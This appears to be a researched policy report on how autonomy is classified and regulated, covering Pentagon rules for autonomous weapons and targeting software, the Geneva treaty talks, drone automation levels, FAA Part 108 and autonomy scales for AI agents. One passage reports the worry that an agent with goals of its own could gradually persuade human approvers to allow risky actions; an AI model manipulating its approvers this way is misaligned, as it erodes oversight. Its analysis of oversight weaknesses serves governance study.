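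A tank moving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 10 km of where reconnaissance saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres. The swarm could respond in three ways:

- **Attack only tanks that sensors have tracked since the approval.** The operator selected these tanks, so the swarm remains semi-autonomous.
- **Ask the operator to approve each tank.** The swarm also remains semi-autonomous, but it needs a working link.
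- **Search the area and attack the tanks it finds.** The software now decides which tanks belonged to the formation, and may be unable to distinguish them from others of the same model.

Tan is unsure whether the directive allows a semi-autonomous swarm to search in this way, even within a fixed area. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the formation would be responsible if the swarm then attacked unlawfully.

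The search looks more like autonomous target selection because the drones search for a target themselves, especially since tanks of a certain model aren't a specific target group under the 2023 directive. The brigade could reply that it limited the attack to one area and that artillery crews also fire at places where they last saw the enemy, but a shell lands roughly where its crew aimed it. The Pentagon could settle most such cases by making an approval lapse when the drones lose track of the vehicles, though commanders would then have to accept that some attacks would fail under jamming.

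### Software that recommends targets

The Pentagon's classes also don't depend on how an operator came to choose a target. Software increasingly does much of the analysis behind that choice. In an example from Good Morning America (2026), an AI system detects 20 people standing beside a vehicle, with weapons nearby, who were not there the day before. It can also identify which planes or artillery are within range and recommend one for the strike.

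If an officer accepts the recommendation and fires a guided missile, the missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The software is not a weapon, since it has no warhead and does not fire anything. Neither would need the senior review that applies to autonomous weapons.

Bondar and Mande regard this as the directive's main weakness. They point to Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield software that combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, and one strike with a small drone can require three to six people, so commanders have a strong incentive to automate coordination. The closest American equivalent, the Maven Smart System, became a formal Pentagon program in March 2026.

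One proposal would treat any software agent as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere. This would cover a program that orders drone attacks on its own, but it is unclear whether it would cover one that leaves final approval to a person. CSIS also suggests covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include programs that need human approval, but it might also include so many mapping and intelligence programs that reviewers could not examine them properly.

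The war in Iran shows how much can depend on software that only assists people. Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026). A single officer approving them all would have had 86 seconds for each. Many officers probably shared the work, so the figure doesn't show how carefully they checked. But human approval can be a weak safeguard when the officer knows little beyond what the computer reports, as it was when a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003.

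Early in the same war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the records were out of date. It is not established that AI proposed the school as a target, and an officer using the same records could have made the same mistake. Either way, a review of the weapon would not have found the error, which was in the records and not in the missile.

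### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a contract dispute over the use of AI in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. It later reportedly asked AI companies to allow their systems to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them.

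On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. A district court issued a preliminary injunction in its favour on March 26, but an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay on April 8. The Congressional Research Service described the denial as undoing the injunction.

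There was no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or any comparable model in an autonomous weapon. The dispute was about who could rule out that use in advance. The directive permits fully autonomous weapons after senior review, but Anthropic's terms would have barred any use of Claude in them.

Both sides have a reasonable case. A developer may know more than military reviewers about how its model fails, and a contract lets it act on that knowledge before anyone is hurt. But the Pentagon worried that a supplier might object to a lawful operation and try to restrict a tool troops relied on. Elected officials and commanders also answer to the public for the use of force in a way that a company does not.

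Like the directive, Anthropic's exclusion did not cover targeting software. Claude could analyse intelligence or suggest targets for people to approve without being part of a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic said the department used its models for intelligence analysis and operational planning. A company that wanted to prevent unreliable target recommendations would need a separate term covering them.

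By early May the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, as Good Morning America reported. On June 5, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to prevent similar disputes. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. The memorandum, which does not name Anthropic, also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

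### The overdue rewrite of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of it, but did not specify which definitions to change. The White House wanted to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also required military AI to be reliable and controllable. It defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Operators could not do this with a drone that hunts for targets on its own while its communications are jammed, so the Pentagon may have to choose between rapid deployment and controllability.

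Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether enemies might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause incidents in allied countries. Such incidents could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to US forces. He also asked about targeting recommendations from "AI-enabled decision support systems", which he listed separately from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He requested answers by June 26.

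Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons and that the current text could accommodate new technology. He still saw an opportunity for Congress to protect the human role in decisions to use force.

A Defense Department official went further and told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this. The official may have meant that a person always decides to deploy the weapon, but many readers would take this as a promise that someone approves each attack.

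The 90-day deadline was September 3, 2026. **As of December 5, the 2023 directive was still the latest public version.** The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so some lawmakers may know whether it was updated.

Meanwhile, Hegseth announced plans on September 30 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials want to nominate its commander by January 7 and have the command ready for initial operations by October 1, 2027. Vincent lists no deadline for the directive.

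### What Congress might require

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of the directive into law. It finished its draft of the annual defence bill on June 10, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions:

- Operators must be able to supervise the systems, intervene and take manual control through a fail-safe.
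- The systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.
- The Pentagon must keep its senior review, meet set criteria for testing, and track failures and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The first requirement appears stricter than the directive, which allows weapons that nobody supervises after launch. Read literally, the requirement would rule out a drone that keeps selecting targets after losing its link. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so it presumably did not intend to ban every weapon that can operate under jamming. Congress would need to clarify whether control before launch is enough to meet the requirement.

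The requirement to keep records would help with disputes like the one over the Kargu-2. Investigators could check whether an operator had marked the target before contact ended, if the weapon had sent its records back or they had survived the explosion. They could also examine why a system had selected a vehicle. The usefulness of the records would still depend largely on who had access to them.

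The House committee's version is less detailed and would mainly require the Pentagon to update its policy. In July the Arms Control Association was unsure whether the Senate provisions would pass. The Senate bill would also give the Pentagon's operational testing office a large role in checking these weapons, but the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

More detailed rules may have little effect if weapon programs don't follow them. In October, NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon AI projects don't always follow the department's guidelines closely. That finding concerns AI projects in general, not compliance with Directive 3000.09.

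### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary and blinding laser weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. A Group of Governmental Experts has been drafting possible elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

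The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. It records this wording as a provisional consensus, because no part of the text is final until the whole text is agreed.

The terms "combination" and "can" could make the Geneva wording broader in practice than the Pentagon's categories. A "combination" of components might include targeting software on a distant server if it works as one system with the drones it controls. "Can" describes capability, so an Altius drone able to complete an attack alone might qualify even if its crews always approve the target. The Pentagon could class the same drone as semi-autonomous based on its intended use. Software that only recommends targets would probably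 remain outside the Geneva wording, because a person still intervenes before the attack.

Many supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules, which would ban autonomous weapons that can't meet basic standards and regulate the rest. At talks in early 2026, one delegation called for a ban on systems that are unpredictable or don't allow adequate human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 14 No. 1*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and limit where, for how long and against what targets militaries could use the others.

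Under the two-tier proposal, states might ban a drone that searches a town for fighters but allow one that attacks warships in a defined area of open sea, even though both could have the same degree of autonomy. The proposal therefore relies less on a single line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, although states would still have to decide which weapons it covers.

The ICRC and many campaigners want the rules to preserve **meaningful human control**. The phrase has no agreed definition, but supporters generally mean that people must understand a weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee its effects, and be able to limit them. American policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch. The commander in Horowitz's example, who sends an uncrewed aircraft to hunt enemy bombers, meets the American requirement. Whether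 that commander also has meaningful human control depends on how far the aircraft can fly, what else is flying there and whether anyone can call it back.

The expert group offered "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as a compromise. States were still arguing about what the phrase meant in September 2025, when 42 of them said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported. The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

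### A mandate without a decision on legal force

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on November 21, 2026, with an agreement that the expert group will continue its work and "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. Once it has finished drafting, the group will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. They and other supporters argue that governments wrote the laws of war without automated targeting in mind. Existing law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, for example, but doesn't specify what a person must know before letting a machine make that distinction. Many supporters also want rules before the weapons become too common to control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted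 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist.

The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. States can agree on such norms faster and revise them as the technology changes, but a government that abandons them in wartime breaks no treaty. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. In an earlier paper, Russia said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

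Russia is right that existing law applies to new weapons. An unlawful attack remains unlawful even if software selected the target. But the disagreement over the Kargu-2 shows how hard it may be to establish who or what selected the target, and existing law doesn't specify which records states should keep. Both countries also have an interest in avoiding limits on weapons they are developing, as critics of the talks point out in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

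Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The experts now have a mandate to draft an instrument, but a single state can still prevent them from adopting it or making it binding. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, as states did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines. They would not need American or Russian consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.

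## Drone rules without a pilot for each aircraft, 2023 to 2026

The first drone rules made a pilot responsible for each flight and based most other duties on the flight's risk, so authorities had little need to rank drones by autonomy. Companies then began planning fleets in which a few people would oversee many drones. In 2023 JARUS, the group of aviation authorities that developed the SORA risk assessment, published a scale of automation levels. In 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) that would not require a certificated pilot. The proposal would base duties mainly on the drone's weight, the size of the fleet and the number of people nearby, not on an automation level.

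### Why authorities began writing levels

Sakakeeny and Bulusu (2022) expected cargo companies to have a few pilots operate many aircraft, because pilots are expensive and scarce. That requires more automation, especially if a control link fails and the aircraft must fly itself. They proposed dividing air travel into functions and classifying the autonomy involved.

JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) describes similar pressure on air traffic control. JARUS expected too many new kinds of aircraft for controllers to manage by current methods without severe restrictions or extra resources. Flight rules also assume that a pilot on board will see and avoid other aircraft. Once software does this, authorities have to decide whether the pilot, the controller or the operating company is responsible for keeping aircraft apart. To decide that, they need a way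 to describe who or what performs each task, which SORA's risk classes don't provide.

JARUS also wanted to settle the vocabulary. Companies were calling drones "autonomous" when people still played a large part in flying them. JARUS reserved the word for systems that can operate entirely without human intervention, according to EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*.

### The JARUS levels

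JARUS grades each function of a drone separately, from 0 to 5. EU Drone Port illustrates the levels with the control of airspeed.

| Level | JARUS name | Division of work | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | The person does everything | The pilot works the throttle with no airspeed reading |
| 1 | Assisted operation | The machine provides information or other limited help | A display shows the airspeed and its limits |
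| 2 | Task reduction | The person leads and the machine does part of the work | The pilot chooses the airspeed and the machine sets the throttle |
| 3 | Supervised automation | The machine leads and the person monitors it continuously | The machine chooses the airspeed while the pilot supervises |
| 4 | Manage by exception | The machine works alone and alerts a person who is available | The machine alerts the pilot if the drone breaches a set limit |
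| 5 | Full automation | The machine works alone and the person usually can't intervene | Nobody monitors or changes the airspeed |

Each JARUS level applies only within an operational design domain, as most SAE levels do, but the numbers don't match SAE's. A JARUS Level 4 function still needs a person who can step in, so it is closer to SAE Level 3 than SAE Level 4. The EU's category of autonomous drone operations begins roughly at JARUS Level 5.

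*JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) presents its method as a standard way to assess automation. The method includes a safety impact assessment and describes the roles of the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulator at each level. Unmanned Airspace's *Final call for feedback on JARUS methodology for evaluating automation* reported that JARUS meant it to help authorities develop rules and to describe specific operations. JARUS did not attach permits or bans to the levels, and its 2024 white paper leaves liability and legal authority to each country.

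### One delivery drone, six grades

Suppose a company uses the method to describe its delivery drone. The drone is invented, and the grades follow JARUS's definitions.

| Function | How the company performs it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the weather | Software shows the wind and the drone's limits, and a person decides whether to launch | 1 |
| Planning the route | A person chooses the main points, and software works out the heights and speeds between them | 2 |
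| Lowering the parcel | Software chooses the moment, and a person watches by camera and can stop it | 3 |
| Avoiding other aircraft | Software steers clear of aircraft that broadcast their position, and alerts a person if one gets too close | 4 |
| Controlling airspeed | Software sets the speed and alerts a person if it breaches a limit | 4 |
| Staying level in gusts | Software adjusts the motors too fast for anyone to intervene | 5 |

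An average grade would mislead, as it would with the ALFUS scores for unmanned systems. The average is about 3.2, which suggests that someone must supervise the drone continuously, but only the parcel drop needs that. If the company replaced its collision-avoidance software with a version that a person had to monitor, the average would fall only to 3.0, yet someone would have to watch for aircraft around the drone throughout the flight. The lowest grade, 1, or the highest, 5, would describe the drone even less well.

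The full profile is more useful to a regulator because it shows when the company needs people. If one person oversees ten drones, and each makes a 20-minute flight with one minute of parcel lowering, that person is busy half the time, and some drones will have to hover until the person is free. The profile also shows which functions to test and under what conditions. For example, the collision-avoidance software is at Level 4 only for aircraft that broadcast their position, and it cannot detect a crop-spraying plane that has no transmitter.

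The method still depends on how the company divides the flight into functions. The company could combine route planning with airspeed control and report one grade for "navigation", which would hide the part that a person does. EU Drone Port makes a similar point about "follow-me" modes, in which a drone tracks a person. Detecting the person, controlling the flight and responding to obstacles may each be at a different level, and the mode as a whole may be at another.

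### EASA's levels for AI

EASA has a separate scale for AI. At Level 1, AI assists people, and at Level 2, people and AI work as a team. Level 3 is advanced automation, which EASA subdivides by whether a person can override the system. The scale doesn't cover an autopilot that uses no AI, even if it would be at JARUS Level 4 or 5.

EASA's first guidance covered only Level 1 machine learning, the lowest level. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2. A company that wants AI to fly a drone without human involvement therefore has the least guidance.

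### Permits and certificates under Part 108

The FAA published its Part 108 proposal on August 7, 2025. In 2024, Congress had ordered a rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), and a June 2025 executive order repeated the instruction (U.S. Department of Transportation privacy assessment, 2025). The proposed rule would replace case-by-case waivers for flights at or below 400 feet (about 120 m). It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg), but none could carry people (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025).

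Operators would need FAA approval for the area where they fly, as well as one of two authorizations. The table shows how these would apply to parcel delivery, based on FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* and Pilot Institute's *Part 108 explained*.

| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Up to 100 drones | Often no fixed limit |
| Weight of each drone | Up to 55 pounds (25 kg) | Up to 110 pounds (50 kg) |
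| People nearby | No flights within half a mile of a group of 100 or more | Such flights allowed, with added conditions |
| FAA review | Prompt | Thorough, with more oversight afterwards |
| Safety management system | Not required | Required |

A company with 100 small drones could therefore need a certificate when it buys one more, even if the software is unchanged. Making the drones more automated would not by itself change whether the company needs a certificate, because all companies would have to use automated drones. Every drone would need a simplified control system, and the FAA would not allow joysticks or other manual flight controls. A person could use buttons or a touchscreen only for simple commands, such as a change of speed, altitude or heading.

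### Who watches the drones

Under Part 108, an **operations supervisor** would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation. A **flight coordinator** would oversee the drones in flight and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate. Coordinators would need at least five hours' experience in the past 12 months with the model of drone they oversee, and people in both roles would have to pass government security checks.

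The FAA's fact sheet lists both positions as required for certificated operators. But according to DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025), which quotes the proposal at length, an operator would need a flight coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one. If the FAA accepted a design whose instructions didn't, the drone could fly with nobody monitoring it.

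The proposal sets no general limit on how many drones one coordinator may oversee. The manufacturer would have to state a ratio in its manual, and the FAA would assess plans to fly several drones at once case by case. A company with 100 drones in the air would need five coordinators at a ratio of 20 drones to one, but only two at 50 to one. This would give manufacturers a commercial reason to state a high ratio, even one that might leave coordinators unable to cope when many drones needed help at once.

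Part 108 drones would not need traditional airworthiness certificates. Instead, the manufacturer would test the design against FAA-accepted industry standards and declare that it complies. The manufacturer would also have to publish the drone's operating limits, test and inspect each aircraft, keep flight data for at least two years and give the FAA access to its facilities and records. The design intent stated in the manual would therefore still matter, but the FAA could compare it with test results.

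The FAA calls its approach a "corporate responsibility model". In a passage that DroneXL quotes, it proposes to "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations". Part 107 relies on the remote pilot, while Part 108 would require the company to ensure that its staff were qualified and its flights safe. The company would also have to record who was assigned to each flight and report malfunctions that took a drone into an unauthorized area.

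### The dispute over right of way

Drones currently have to give way to all other aircraft. Part 108 would give a drone priority over a crewed aircraft except in four situations, which FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists:

- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out, a standard aviation transmitter, or an approved alternative.
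- It is in the controlled airspace around busier airports, known as Class B and C.
- It is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- It is over one of the most densely populated areas.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments that the FAA counted discussed this change. (FLYING, an aviation magazine, put the total at over a million, and the FAA's notice doesn't explain the difference.) Many commenters doubted that crewed aircraft could give way in practice. A drone broadcasts its position through a system called Remote ID, but crewed aircraft have no means of receiving it, according to DroneXL, so their pilots would have to see the drone. If a crop-spraying plane is flying at 60 metres per second towards a drone approaching at 30, a pilot who first sees the drone 450 metres away has five seconds to avoid it.

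The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) said that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Helicopter operators objected to "shielded" areas, within 50 feet (15 m) of power lines, railways, bridges and pipelines, where drones would not need collision-avoidance technology. The FAA reasoned that crewed aircraft seldom fly there. *Part 108*, by the helicopter trade association VAI, reports that a small sample of its members flew more than 25,000 hours a year within 50 feet of structures. Some crewed aircraft therefore fly there routinely, although the figure doesn't show how often a drone would be in the same place.

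One solution would be to require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. The FAA proposed this only for Class B and C airspace and the most densely populated areas, and some commenters said the technology was unproven and prohibitively expensive even there. Alex Norman of the drone maker Matternet told Aerospace America that companies were asking what equipment they would need to avoid other aircraft. Another solution would be to require every low-flying aircraft to carry a transmitter. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but didn't propose it because of the cost to aircraft owners. Many commenters favoured cheaper portable devices, while a smaller group thought drone companies should bear more of the cost of sharing the airspace.

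In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days on this subject alone. It asked which portable devices already existed, how soon others could reach the market, and whether they should warn a pilot when they stop working. A warning matters because, under the proposal, a pilot whose transmitter failed could lose priority over drones without knowing it. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) says that a later report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

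**On December 3, 2026, the final rule was still under review** at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which received it on July 10. The law requires the FAA to issue the rule by December 7, 16 months after the proposal. The agency published the proposal more than ten months late. Any of the proposal's provisions could still change in the final rule.

### A responsible company or a nominal pilot

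The argument for holding the company responsible is that it controls most of what makes a flight safe. It chooses the drones, trains the staff, sets the schedule and decides how many drones each person watches. A coordinator who can only order a change of speed, altitude or heading controls much less. Uber had made similar choices about its test cars before the Tempe crash, but prosecutors charged only the safety driver. An investigator working under Part 108 could examine the company's staffing and maintenance records as well as the coordinator's conduct.

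Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* says the proposal's most important implication is the move from remote pilot to flight coordinator, and concedes that the FAA might be right about it. A rule requiring a pilot for each drone would either keep fleets small or encourage companies to name pilots who did almost nothing.

Critics worry that nobody with professional standing will be left to refuse an unsafe flight. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former licensed aircraft dispatcher, calls for greater accountability for anyone who makes operational decisions. A pilot or dispatcher who approves a dangerous flight may lose their licence, but an unlicensed coordinator has less to lose by going along with the company and may be fired for objecting. The FAA could address much of this concern by licensing operations supervisors, without requiring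 a pilot for each drone.

Some drone companies worry instead that the FAA is removing people too quickly. Industry groups and many operators objected to the ban on manual control, according to DLA Piper (2025). They also wanted companies that already fly BVLOS under waivers to have a simple way to move to Part 108, since the FAA plans to stop issuing new waivers. Otherwise, a company with years of safe flights under a skilled pilot would have to change its equipment and the way it works.

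Under the proposal, one person could still be blamed for a company's decisions. The operations supervisor would be "directly responsible" for every drone in the fleet, much as a remote pilot is for one. That supervisor might answer for 100 drones but have no say over the budget or the choice of aircraft.

Even so, it makes more sense to hold a company responsible than a pilot who can do little more than press "land", as long as the FAA checks the staffing ratios and the manufacturers' test results. The objection about right of way is harder to answer, because a company's liability may compensate a helicopter crew's families after a collision but doesn't help the crew see a drone in time.

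## Autonomy levels proposed for AI agents, 2023 to 2026

The JARUS levels describe drones, whose functions engineers can list in advance. An **AI agent** is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or a payment account. Agents are harder to grade than drones because the same agent may do tasks as different as drafting a report and paying invoices. Since 2023, researchers and companies have proposed at least a dozen autonomy scales for agents, several of them modelled on SAE's driving levels. None of these scales creates a legal duty by itself, but some of those who proposed them want courts or regulators to use them.

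### From capability to liability

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, included an early autonomy scale. The paper mainly ranked AI systems by capability, but it also defined six levels of autonomy for how people work with them. At Level 0, a person works without AI. At Levels 1 to 4, the AI system is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and then an expert that leads the work. At Level 5, it is an independent agent.

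Morris and colleagues wrote that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels but doesn't determine which level people choose. For example, even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a driving examiner may still need a Level 0 car. They thought Level 5 would become likely only with AI that performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks.

*Levels of Autonomy*, by Smakman, Soder and colleagues (2024), proposed a scale to help decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. Interface, a European think tank, published a fuller version, *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, in 2025. That version's five levels depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and which outside tools the agent can reach. Users would generally be liable at Levels 1 to 3, and more of the liability would pass to developers at Levels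 4 and 5, although the document's summary starts this shift at Level 3.

If an office agent orders 100 chairs instead of 10, the customer would probably bear the loss at Level 2, and the developer might bear it at Level 5. Developers would therefore have a reason to aim for a lower level, perhaps by adding a confirmation button. Interface sees this incentive as an advantage because it would encourage developers to build in points where users can intervene. That is true if users read what they confirm, but otherwise the button mainly shifts the loss to them, as the Level 2 label can do to drivers.

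Interface based its proposal on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which it describes as relying on levels of autonomy. The Act relies on official authorisation instead. Interface acknowledges that agents have no comparable authorisation, so it would keep some duty on users to choose and oversee them carefully. Otherwise, people might deploy the most autonomous agents because someone else would pay for the damage.

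### Grading the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability and tools. By this definition, a simple agent that can only use a calculator but runs unattended all day has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

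A hypothetical agent illustrates the levels. At each level, it has the same model, tools and computer, and a user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | Control the user needs | Example from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user plans the work | Agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves | Microsoft Copilot |
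| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan that the user can edit, then shares the work | User can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3. Consultant | Does most of the work and asks which topics to explore further | Ways to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4. Approver | Works alone except when it needs a password or a decision confirmed | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | Devin |
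| 5. Observer | Produces the whole report unaided | Emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

Levels 3 and 4 differ in how much the user contributes. A Level 3 agent might ask what the report should look like, while a Level 4 agent proposes a bullet-pointed document and asks the user to confirm. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention, and that an agent with goals of its own could gradually persuade them to allow risky actions.

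The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, reached Level 5 on this scale long before AI met the standard that Morris and colleagues expected Level 5 to require. The comparison is loose because the two scales define Level 5 differently, but it supports the claim that autonomy is a choice. A developer can let an agent run unsupervised whether or not it does the work well.

Feng and colleagues count another AI system as a possible "user", so an agent could be at Level 4 of their scale with software approving its actions and no person involved. A legislature that adopted the scale would have to close this gap by specifying that the approver must be human.

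### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose an **autonomy certificate**, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The issuer would be an outside body. It could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the AI evaluator METR, or a company. Certification would have four steps:

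1. The developer submits a working agent for private testing, with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent will stay at or below the stated level.
2. The outside body runs its own tests to check that evidence.
3. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate that other developers and agents can read. If not, it asks for a revised agent or autonomy case.
4. The developer renews the certificate whenever the agent's specifications or environment change, with a faster review for minor updates.

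An autonomy certificate, unlike an SAE driving level, would require a test and an independent examiner. The renewal rule would also apply to changes a company might consider routine, such as giving an agent a tool that can edit a database. But developers update agents often, so the certifier would need enough staff to keep up.

The proposed test, called an assisted evaluation, measures how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it is at Level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. If it fails, a user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, gives advice in the round after that, and so on until the agent passes. If the pass mark is 80%, an agent that scores 60% alone and 85% with approvals is at Level 4.

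This test partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. A weak agent might pass only with constant help and so receive a low level, even if its developer intends it to run unattended. If the law imposed lighter duties at lower levels, the lightest duties would apply to an agent that makes many mistakes with nobody watching. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so this problem is common.

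A certificate is also a weak indicator of how much harm an agent could do. For example, Feng and colleagues describe similar risks from an agent that can earn money by itself (Level 5) and one that can do so after a simple approval (Level 4).

### Profiles instead of a single level

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts SAE's levels into an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. It adds scales for efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity (how complicated its aims can be) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do), and uses the scales to grade four systems.

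| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy grade, although AlphaGo can affect only a game and Claude can operate a computer. A permit rule based on autonomy alone would treat them alike. The ALFUS group had earlier used the example of a washing machine to make the same argument about unmanned vehicles.

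Efficacy is the most useful addition for a regulator, but its definition fits agents poorly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it by the size of an agent's effects and the kind of environment it acts in, which may be simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that the agent affects the outside world only through people. An agent that transfers money online fits none of these categories, because the transfer is real, involves no physical object and may need no human help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude mainly in the mediated category but note that it can act more directly through other software.

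Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that an agent's profile changes when a developer adds tools or memory, and ask when an agent becomes a different one. California's regulators faced a similar question about Tesla's City Streets feature and the driverless system Tesla had promised. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest reassessing agents regularly for each deployment, which avoids deciding whether an updated agent is a new one.

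*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a simpler scheme with two dimensions. It combines autonomy levels adapted from Feng and colleagues with five levels of "agency", and relates each to legal limits. Privacy law may restrict which data an agent can access, for example, while other rules reserve certain decisions for people.

### Reading autonomy from code and permissions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by inspecting their code without running them. It examines applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, and rates five features as lower, middle or higher autonomy.

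| Feature | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host computer |
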